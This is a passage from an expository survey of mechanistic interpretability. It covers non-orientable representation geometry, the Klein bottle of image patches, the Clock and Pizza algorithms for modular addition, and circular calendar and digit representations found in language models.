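The simplest remedy is to measure the concept's strength without its sign. In the plane of w(c), the concept contributes the coordinates s cos(c/2) and s sin(c/2), whose squares add up to s² in every context. This would be enough for a monitor that only detects when a concept is strongly present, but useless where the two ends require opposite responses, as with true and false. Noise also raises the squared readout on average instead of canceling out.

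To keep the sign, we can divide the loop into regions and train a probe for each. With four regions of 90°, the response never falls below 0.92. We can match the signs of neighbouring probes at three of the four boundaries, but they will disagree at the fourth, where a tiny change of context turns a reading of +s into −s. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike prove this for two regions that overlap at both ends. The regions have signs ν₁ and ν₂, and the probes agree at one overlap only if ν₁ν₂ = +1 and at the other only if ν₁ν₂ = −1, so they cannot agree at both. We can only choose where the jump falls, preferably in contexts that seldom occur.

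Another remedy is to treat each context as two points, one for the first trip round the loop and one for the second. If c runs from 0° to 720°, w(c) returns to itself and its sign is consistent throughout. This longer loop is a two-sheeted cover of the original. *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors* (Beketov and Snopov, 2026) does the same for the Klein bottle, whose two-sheeted cover is a torus, and flips one of the two coordinates on the second sheet.

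This requires one extra bit to record the sheet, and the context alone does not determine that bit. A system that moves continuously through contexts could keep the bit in memory. A single prompt has no such history, so someone would have to assign its sheet by convention, and this would reintroduce the jump.

None of this means that the activation has lost information. For a Möbius band made from a cylinder with angle θ and height h, van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, derive five features that take the same values at the two cylinder points that stand for one point of the band:

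cos 2θ, sin 2θ, (h − ½)², (h − ½) cos θ, (h − ½) sin θ.

With c = 2θ and s = h − ½, these are cos c, sin c, s² and the two coordinates of s·w(c). The last two determine s². Together, the coordinates vary continuously and identify the context and the exact point on its line, but they don't provide a continuous signed number. Later layers may never need one if they can use the whole set of coordinates.

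A designer can also build a network in which the choice of sign makes no difference. In *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks*, Weiler, Verlinde and colleagues (2021) built one for images on a Möbius strip. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, but a Möbius strip has no smooth way to choose which way round the filter goes everywhere. They therefore used only filters whose output changes in a known way when the filter is mirrored. Their network did better than one without this restriction.

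### The Klein bottle of image patches

The best-known non-orientable surface in real data comes from photographs. In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov, de Silva and colleagues (2008) studied patches of 3 by 3 pixels, treating the nine brightness values of each patch as a point in nine dimensions. *Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009) describes the data and method in more detail.

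The photographs show the Dutch city of Groningen and the countryside around it. Earlier researchers drew 5,000 random patches from each photograph and kept the 20% with the most contrast, because most patches are nearly uniform and would otherwise dominate the data. They then subtracted each patch's average brightness and divided by its contrast. This produced about 4.5 million points on a seven-dimensional surface. The points are spread over the whole surface but are much denser in some places than in others.

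To find the dense regions, the 2008 team measured the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and kept the points with the shortest distances. They then used persistent homology, a method that connects points closer than some threshold. As the threshold grows, it counts the separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed hollows. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones are probably noise.

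With k = 300 and the densest 30% of a sample of 50,000 points, one loop survived. Its patches brighten steadily in one direction, and that direction turns through 360° around the loop. With k = 15, which preserves finer detail, five loops survived. They fit a shape made of three circles, which are the original loop, one circle for vertical patterns and one for horizontal patterns. Each of the two added circles crosses the original at two points and runs from steady gradients to bars and back.

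The three circles sit naturally on a Klein bottle. To see why, describe a patch by the direction θ₁ in which its brightness varies and by a phase θ₂, which sets the profile along that direction. Beketov and Snopov use the formula

F(x, y) = sin θ₂ · t + cos θ₂ · (2t² − 1), where t = x cos θ₁ + y sin θ₁.

At θ₂ = 0° the patch is a dark bar between bright sides, at 90° an edge that brightens along θ₁, at 180° a bright bar, and at 270° an edge that brightens in the opposite direction. Turning θ₁ by 180° replaces t with −t, which reverses the edge part and leaves the bar part unchanged. Replacing θ₂ with −θ₂ undoes the reversal, so (θ₁ + 180°, −θ₂) describes the same patch as (θ₁, θ₂). A half turn of θ₁ therefore gives the same circle of patches with θ₂ running backwards, which makes the surface a Klein bottle rather than a torus.

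At first, keeping 40% or 50% of the points instead of 30% did not reveal the whole surface. The enclosed hollow that a Klein bottle should have in this kind of count was missing. Carlsson attributes this to the fact that bars that are neither vertical nor horizontal are rare in photographs. The team therefore chose 30 random points from that part of the theoretical surface, found the real patches closest to them, and added those patches to a sample of 10,000. The counts were then one piece, two loops and one hollow.

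A torus and a Klein bottle have the same counts of loops and hollows modulo 2, so the team also counted modulo 3. On a Klein bottle, the loop of phases comes back reversed after a trip round the surface, so it equals its own negative, and twice the loop counts as zero. The loop still counts modulo 2, but both it and the hollow disappear modulo 3. The photographs gave the counts for a Klein bottle.

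The hypothesis was used to choose the patches that completed the surface. These were real patches, but an unguided search of the densest data found only the three circles. Carlsson therefore describes the patches as concentrated around a Klein bottle, but much less densely near the slanted bars. A second study, *A topological analysis of high-contrast patches in natural images*, found Klein bottles in different image data for every patch size from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, although the part of the data with this shape shrank as the patches grew.

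A Stanford thesis, *Topology of spaces of micro-images, and an application to texture discrimination*, uses the Klein bottle to distinguish textures. It places a texture's patches on the surface and describes their distribution by coefficients like those of a Fourier series.

Reversing the contrast of an image patch F gives −F but doesn't change its orientation. A probe for "horizontal" must therefore accept both F and −F, and reject both a vertical patch and its reverse. By the proof about the rod, no linear probe on the pixels can do this. A small network can do it easily if one unit computes a score f and keeps only its positive part, another does the same for −f, and the network adds the two to get |f|.

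### Filters in convolutional networks

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network responds most strongly to patches that resemble it. If patches from photographs cluster around a Klein bottle, we might expect trained filters to do the same. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Gabrielsson (2018) applied similar topological methods to the weights of trained image networks and found the weights "quite consistent" with the earlier results for patches.

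However, the clearest match is with the circle of edges. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) credits Carlsson and Gabrielsson with showing that VGG16, a widely used image classifier, learns these edge filters. The circle of edges is the part of the Klein bottle where θ₂ = 90°. This circle is orientable on its own, so finding it in a network is much weaker evidence than finding the whole surface. *Topological Deep Learning* also fixes some filters at points spread over the whole Klein bottle, with the aim of faster training. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes layers that leave the weights trainable but arrange the channels on a circle or a Klein bottle, which determines how the channels connect.

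These findings concern weights, but probes read activations. Before any non-linear step, each first-layer filter's response to a patch is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. If any two different patches produce different sets of responses, patches that form a Klein bottle produce activations that also form one. Later layers may or may not preserve this shape.

Not every family of oriented features leads to a sign reversal. A straight bar looks the same after a 180° rotation, but an arc bulges the opposite way and looks the same only after 360°. A group of neurons that detect curves at different angles can therefore represent the angle by its cosine and sine, without doubling it.

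Beketov and Snopov checked the topology of the filters given by F, which they call Gabor–Klein filters. They sampled 500 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and computed the sample's loops and hollows modulo 2 and modulo 3. The results matched a Klein bottle, as the formula requires, which confirms that a grid of nine pixels preserves the shape. They did not test which filters a network learns by itself.

### Tests on synthetic shapes

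Three other experiments from 2026 started from known non-orientable surfaces and tested whether neural networks could detect or represent them. All three used autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from those numbers.

Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike trained several small autoencoders on overlapping regions of a surface, each with a two-number code. Where two regions overlap, decoding with one autoencoder and encoding with the other gives a map from the first code to the second. The sign of this map's determinant shows whether it preserves or reverses orientation. As with the regional probes above, they then try to give each region a plus or minus sign so that overlapping regions have opposite signs if the map between them reverses orientation and the same sign if it preserves it. If no assignment works, the surface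 is non-orientable.

The Möbius band test used 1,500 points sampled in three dimensions and two regions that overlap in two separate places. The map between the regions reversed orientation in one overlap and preserved it in the other, so no assignment of orientations to the two regions was consistent. All five training runs correctly identified the band as non-orientable, and all five runs on a sphere correctly identified it as orientable.

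The Klein bottle was harder. With 1,000 points in four dimensions and eight regions, three of five runs correctly classified the surface as non-orientable, and the other two classified it as orientable. In both failures, the determinant had the wrong sign at one or a few points inside an overlap (such as one point out of 49), which shows that the map was degenerate nearby. A researcher could have discarded those runs for this reason without knowing the right answer.

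The final test used 5,625 images of 10 by 10 pixels, each showing a blurred line. A line turned by 180° is the same line, and the images together form a projective plane. Four of the five runs passed the checks, and all four gave the right answer. But the measured error in the encoders' and decoders' local behaviour averaged 12.9, and the theorems guarantee the test only when a related error is below 1. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike suggest that their measure overstates the relevant error when the data have many more dimensions than the surface.

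van Hulst and colleagues worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a small cloud of possible codes and penalise clouds that stray from a chosen distribution. The usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution on flat space. Their method replaces it with a distribution on a circle, a torus, a Möbius band or another shape that the researcher specifies.

To test it on a Möbius band, they drew 2,000 points, used a fixed network to turn each point into 50 numbers, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All models had two-dimensional codes and a penalty of similar size. One version also had anchors, which pin some inputs to their known positions on the band. Lower is better in all the results below. "Consistency error" measures how much a randomly drawn code's output changes when the model encodes and decodes it again, and "distance distortion"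 compares distances between codes with distances on the true band.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Consistency error | Distance distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.327 |
| Möbius | 0.167 | 0.209 | 0.078 | 0.294 |
| Möbius with anchors | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.100 | 0.067 |

The Gaussian model reconstructed new inputs as well as the best Möbius model, even though a Möbius band cannot fit into a plane without tearing or overlapping. However, the Gaussian model did worse on the distances. The Möbius model without anchors reconstructed worst, because it often stopped using the position across the band. When van Hulst and colleagues varied the penalty strength and repeated the training with 50 random seeds, the anchored Möbius model had a lower reconstruction error than the Gaussian model except at very weak penalties, where the Gaussian model's error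 was equal or slightly lower.

Much of the improvement in distances may come from the anchors, because they supply true positions and the distortion score measures agreement with true positions. The experiment did not include a Gaussian model with anchors to test this. The matching shape alone reduced distortion from the Gaussian's 0.296 to 0.082 on a cylinder, but only from 0.327 to 0.294 on the Möbius band.

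Beketov and Snopov got similarly mixed results for the Klein bottle. They first tried to train a VAE on the Gabor–Klein filters, but found these hard to learn with small networks, so they switched to 100,000 artificial images of a circle drawn at random positions on a square whose edges are joined to form a Klein bottle. The Klein-bottle VAE reconstructed these images better than a VAE with a torus, but worse than an ordinary VAE with a flat two-dimensional code. On a score that compares the loops and hollows of the images with those of their reconstructions, the ordinary VAE eventually did about as well as the Klein-bottle VAE, but it spread its codes over a much larger area.

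All these networks learned from data that researchers had generated from a known surface, and the VAEs had the shape built in. The results show that small networks can represent such shapes and that the sign test can detect them in clean samples, but they give no evidence that a language model trained to predict text forms one. Applying the sign test to a language model would also be much harder. The test requires the number of dimensions of the surface and many samples from every part of it, whereas activations vary with topic, wording and many other things besides the concept under study. The guarantees did not apply even to the images of lines, which had only 100 dimensions. The Gaussian results also show that a flat model can reconstruct a Möbius band accurately on average, so good reconstruction of a language model's activations from a flat code would not rule out a non-orientable shape.

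## Controlled training: networks that learn modular arithmetic

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. Researchers train small networks to predict (a + b) mod p from a and b. Each number is a separate token, so the input does not encode that 4 comes after 3.

Modular arithmetic is the cleanest experimental test of how a network represents a cyclic concept. The concept is known to be cyclic because adding the modulus p to either number leaves the answer unchanged. With p = 113 there are only 113² = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test the network on all of them, and the network is small enough for them to inspect every weight. These networks also show grokking, where a network suddenly begins to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. The survey *Understanding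 AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of how to track a mechanism as it forms during training.

In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that the vectors a network learns for the numbers can form a circle. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then explained how a network adds with such circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method, and called the first the Clock and the second the Pizza. Later work has confirmed the circles but disputes how different the two methods are.

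### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. The network looks up a vector of 128 numbers (an embedding) for each input, combines the two vectors through attention, and passes the result through 512 neurons. It then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

The algorithm uses several frequencies. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by w = 360° × k/p. The network does three things at each frequency.

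First, it places each number on a circle, a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).

Second, it multiplies these coordinates to add the angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Third, it scores each possible answer c by

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc,

and adds up the scores from all frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

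The second step is the rotation that moved every weekday to the next, except that the angle is now wb.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, where w ≈ 51.43°. The number 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434). The products give

cos w(a + b) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
sin w(a + b) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975,

which is the position of 2 on the circle. The answer 2 therefore scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

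### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' main network had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, with an error under 0.55%.

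Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gave almost exactly the formulas above. For the cosine at frequency 14, the projection was 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, plus smaller terms. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they differ by about 2%. Across the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93–98% of the variation in the projection.

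A single linear direction can thus read the cosine of the sum's angle at one frequency. The network also needs the sine, because sums of 1 and 112 have the same cosines at all five frequencies, just as Sunday and Tuesday get the same reading from a probe that points at Monday.

To check that the network relies on these directions, Nanda and colleagues ablated (removed) parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

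| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network did slightly better when only the predicted parts remained, presumably because the rest was left over from memorising. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because they show that the network uses the circles.

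The five circles together occupy ten dimensions, so they fit the flat-subspace reading of the linear representation hypothesis and contradict the one-line reading.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With a single frequency, the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its neighbours on the circle follows the same formula as for a probe that isolates one day of the week. For p = 113 this gap is only 0.0015, so a little noise can change the answer.

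Changing the frequency doesn't widen this gap, because when p is prime it only rearranges the same 113 points around the circle. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full cycle. At frequency 52, neighbours differ by 50. So a wrong answer that scores nearly as well as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much worse at another.

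If we give Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies equal weight, the correct answer scores 5. The highest-scoring wrong answers, which differ from it by 16, get about 2.59. The gap is 2.41, more than a thousand times as large as the gap with one frequency. Answers that differ from the correct one by 1 score about −1.97, so consecutive numbers are no longer hard to tell apart.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good gap grows only logarithmically with p. At p = 113, the paper's formula implies that six random frequencies give a gap of more than 0.6 with at least 90% probability. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. A network can solve the task with a single frequency, but such solutions were rare and appeared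 only at extreme training settings.

They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 together determine its remainder after division by 91. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one number in all the groups.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

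### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies one part of the input by weights computed from another. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability in a network with p = 59 by fixing the attention weights, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before passing them to its neurons. The embeddings still formed circles, but the network used them differently.

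Let α = wa and β = wb. Adding the two points gives

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The first factor is an amplitude, and the second is a unit vector at half the summed angle, so all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

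In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the two points add up to (−1.123, −1.409), which is 1.80 from the centre at an angle of 231.43°. The answer 2 has an angle of 102.86°, so its line runs through 51.43° and 231.43°. The pair 0 + 2 has the same answer, but its points add up to (0.777, 0.975), which is 1.25 from the centre at 51.43°. The two sums lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre.

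The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, as with the unmarked rod. No linear readout can do this, but an absolute value can, and the network can compute one with pairs of ReLU neurons, which keep only the positive part of their input.

To recover the full angle, Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which is never off by more than 0.17. It doubles the angle approximately, as the products of coordinates did exactly for the rod.

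With X and Y for the two coordinates of the sum, the example gives

|X| − |Y| = 1.123 − 1.409 ≈ −0.285
(|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/√2 = (2.532 − 0.285)/1.414 ≈ 1.589.

These approximate the cosine and sine of 102.86°, each multiplied by the length 1.80. Scoring the answers as in the Clock's third step gives 1.61 for the correct answer 2, 1.06 for 1, 0.95 for 3, and negative scores for the other four.

The weakness of this method is that the amplitude of the sum depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, their points cancel and the sum is at the centre, where all the lines meet. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the amplitude is only 0.05 for the most nearly opposite pairs, compared with 2 for equal numbers.

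Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Their Clock network got 100% right with three circles. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

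### The half-angle and the Möbius band

The amplitude and the unit vector are determined only up to a shared change of sign. α and α + 360° are the same angle, but adding 360° to α adds 180° to both half-angles, which reverses the unit vector and changes the sign of the amplitude. The two changes cancel, so the sum of the points stays the same.

Let σ = α + β be the total angle and s the amplitude. The sum of the two points is then

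s · (cos(σ/2), sin(σ/2)),

which is the earlier formula for a direction that comes back negated, with σ as the context and s as the strength of the concept.

Order doesn't matter in addition, so we can treat (a, b) and (b, a) as the same pair. The set of all such pairs forms a Möbius band. For a given σ, the unordered pairs of points on the circle form a line segment, along which s runs from −2 to 2. The two points coincide at both ends of the segment and are opposite each other in the middle. When σ increases by 360°, the unit vector reverses, so a pair that had amplitude s now has amplitude −s. The segment therefore returns to its starting place upside down, which gives the band its half twist.

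Mathematicians have long known that unordered pairs of points on a circle form a Möbius band. ThatsMaths' *Moebiquity* (2018) obtains the band from a torus by treating (x, y) and (y, x) as the same point, so the diagonal x = y becomes the edge. *Finite subset spaces of S1* gives the same result for sets of one or two points on a circle, with the single points as the edge. Zhong and colleagues do not mention a Möbius band, and its connection to the Pizza algorithm is derived from the half-angle formula.

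The derivation does not imply that the network's activations form a Möbius band, because adding the two points on the circle turns the band into an ordinary disc, which is orientable. The sum identifies the unordered pair as long as s is not zero, but all opposite pairs sum to the centre, whatever their σ. This shrinks the middle loop of the band to a point. The pairs on that loop are the ones the Pizza algorithm cannot handle.

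The absolute value removes the sign ambiguity because it gives the same result for s and −s. The network can discard the sign because the answer depends only on σ. A task that also needed the sign of s would face the obstacle described for non-orientable line fields.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support this account. They trained a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², which have the same value at x and −x, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, which reverse sign when x does. Both are about the same as guessing (4.3%).

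They also found the doubled angle in the weights. If a neuron's input weights follow cos(wj + φ) as the number j varies, its output weights follow cos(wj + 2φ). Each neuron contributes unwanted terms as well as the correct cosine, but most of the unwanted terms cancel because the neurons' phases φ are spread evenly around the circle. For an idealised network that uses x² and all frequencies, He and colleagues prove that two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b modulo p, each half as high as the correct one when a and b differ. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 3 and 1.

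### What later work confirmed and revised

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies, starting with Liu and colleagues', that found circular structure in networks trained on modular addition. To explain this structure, *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that once a network has learned that neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers matters, its embeddings must lie along a closed helix on a high-dimensional torus. The helix is a single loop that winds around several circles at once, like the loops with several harmonics described earlier.

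Which frequencies a network learns depends partly on chance. He et al. prove that when a network starts from small random weights, the frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that comes to dominate usually starts out strong, with input and output phases that already nearly match. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encoded the numbers as shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves, and the network learned the waves one at a time, starting with the strongest.

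The distinction between the Clock and the Pizza has held up less well. Zhong and colleagues found a fairly sharp transition between the two as they gradually replaced fixed attention with ordinary attention. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network use nearly the same representation. They trained 703 networks of each of four types with p = 59, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU.

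In a network with fixed attention, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. The same was true of a network with ordinary attention, even though it was a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A third type, which adds the embeddings, also gave a disc. In a fourth type, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added, the neurons' inputs formed a torus and needed four directions, each explaining about 25% of the variation.

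The team checked these shapes in networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts each, using persistent homology, the same method used on the image patches. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. The first layer usually gave a disc, or a torus when the embeddings were side by side, and later layers gave discs or circles. Some apparent discs in the final scores were rings with a hole too small for the method to detect.

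These results are consistent with Nanda and colleagues' measurements. The disc describes the inputs to the neurons, and the ReLU can double the angle to give the cosines and sines of a + b in their outputs. It is still unclear how much of the multiplication happens in attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not occur in practice, but they also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention already receive a term in a + b. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how strongly the scores respond to each of the two inputs, also showed a clear average difference between networks with fixed and ordinary attention. The evidence therefore suggests that the two kinds of network are nearly the same rather than identical.

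The torus avoids the sign ambiguity. Because the embeddings are side by side, the network has all four coordinates and can represent the two angles separately. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network can add correctly in this way. In its construction, each neuron has separate random phases for a and b, and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

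Even on this task, the embeddings do not always form clean circles. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings, although all of these networks answered every validation question correctly. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated three-dimensional curves. The measure requires each of the first four principal components to follow a single cosine wave almost perfectly, so a component that mixes two frequencies fails. Some of the rejected networks may therefore still use circles that the measure does not detect.

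### One task and no text

All these networks are trained on a single task, without any text. They use the number 5 only in sums modulo p, and the task favours a cyclic representation. Most of the training runs also included weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions with small weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without weight decay or some similar constraint did not generalise at all.

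Training on modular arithmetic shows that networks can learn circular representations and compute with them, but it does not establish that language models do so. In a language model's training text, the same number appears in prices, dates and page references, and most sums are in ordinary base 10, not modulo a fixed prime. Similarly, the word "Monday" can matter for a deadline, a mood or a song title as well as for its place in the week.

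## Probing studies: calendar, clock and number circles in language models

Researchers have found that language models represent several concepts as circles. The best known are the weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, an open-weights model with 7 billion parameters.

### Calendar circles from sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders so that they could search without first guessing the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of vectors and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both approximation error and the use of many vectors at once. Researchers usually interpret each dictionary vector as a separate concept.

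A sparse autoencoder should represent a circle with a group of dictionary vectors. If it had only two vectors to cover the circle's plane, it would need both for almost every point. The sparsity penalty is smaller if the dictionary contains many vectors spread around the circle and each point uses only the nearest. Neighbouring vectors in such a group point in similar directions.

Engels and colleagues linked every pair of dictionary vectors whose cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) exceeded a threshold, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Vectors on opposite sides of a circle can share a cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. They also tried spectral clustering, a more elaborate way to group items by similarity. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's vectors and plotted the result on its principal components.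 In layer 7 of GPT-2, they found rings for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found rings for the weekdays and months.

The rings usually appear on the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the ring's radius grows with it, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is more like a cone. On this view, each weekday is a ray from the tip, as in Olah's remark about "Tuesday, more or less strongly", and the circle is a slice across the cone. Intensity also confounds single-direction readouts, because a faint Monday and a strong Tuesday can have the same score. Dividing by the radius removes the intensity, but measuring the radius takes two directions.

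### Testing for irreducibility

Engels and colleagues also tested whether their clusters were irreducible, because a ring in a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a feature needs two dimensions. By their definition, a feature f is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b for which either a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or the data are a mixture of two groups that never overlap, with b constant in one of them. Any Gaussian cloud is reducible, because some rotation makes its axes independent. A code with a separate axis for each breed of dog is also reducible, because each dog in the data has only one breed.

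Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the team measured how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. A high value means that no rotation makes the two parts independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

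where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. It is the largest share of points that fit inside one thin, straight band. With ε = 0.1, the band extends a tenth of the root-mean-square value of v·f + c to either side of a line. In a mixture, a whole group of points lies on such a line, so the index is high. For seven equally common days at the corners of a heptagon, it would be only 2/7, or about 29%, because no line passes through more than two corners.

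Engels and colleagues computed both indices for up to four planes in each of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, averaged them over the planes, and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). The weekday cluster came 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. A second ranking, by the better of each cluster's positions on the two indices, placed them 8th, 105th and 12th.

Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking supports the finding but did not produce it. Several other clusters scored higher, and the team could not say why they found so few interpretable ones. They may have failed to recognise some, or most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The indices are purely statistical, so a high rank does not show that the model uses the feature. They tested that separately by intervening on the weekday and month circles in larger models.

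### Closed loops and open ones

The ring of years is puzzling because 1999 does not come just before 1900. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and found a winding curve, which they treat as a timeline with two ends. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance from 1900 along these links. The resulting order matched the calendar almost perfectly (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). The years are therefore better described as a bent line than as a cycle.

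The weekdays and months in Mistral 7B form loops that also bend through a third dimension, which the usual flat plots don't show. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending is useful because each added dimension lets later layers read more functions of the day or month with a weighted sum, as added harmonics do on the heptagon of weekdays.

Modell and colleagues also found loops in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turns text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The 365 dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed a loop. Colour names did too, running from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The names came from an online survey, and the team removed pale, washed-out and ambiguous ones, so the remaining names differed mainly in hue. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in Llama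 3.1 8B form a bowl-shaped surface, on which hue changes around the bowl and lightness also varies. Researchers disagree about whether models represent the time of day as a circle.

### Digits in base 10

Whole numbers have no natural cycle, but their digits do, since the last digit returns to 0 after 9. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) suspected from the errors models make that they store digits separately. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that stored each number as one noisy quantity should instead miss by small amounts.

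Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent numbers digit by digit. They gave the models the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of them. In base b, the target for a digit t was the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)). On the other 200 numbers, the base-10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its base-10 digits do not simply reflect how the text is split into tokens.

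A single circular probe for the whole number, with 2,000 points on one circle, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Comparing it with probes for single digits is not quite fair, because neighbouring points on its circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. The failure shows that one circle is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, but the models may still represent a number's overall size.

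A circular probe can be highly accurate even if the digits don't form a circle in the model's activations. If the average activations for the ten digits span at least nine dimensions, a linear map can place them at evenly spaced points on a circle in any order, with 3 next to 8 as easily as next to 4. The probes therefore show that the models store each digit in an easily readable form. The evidence for a circle in the usual order comes from principal-component plots and an intervention.

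Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the activation along a probe's two directions. This half turn should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, for example turning 375 into 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. Steering along a single line towards a chosen number succeeded in under 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably has other copies of the number, or has already passed some of the information on by layer 3.

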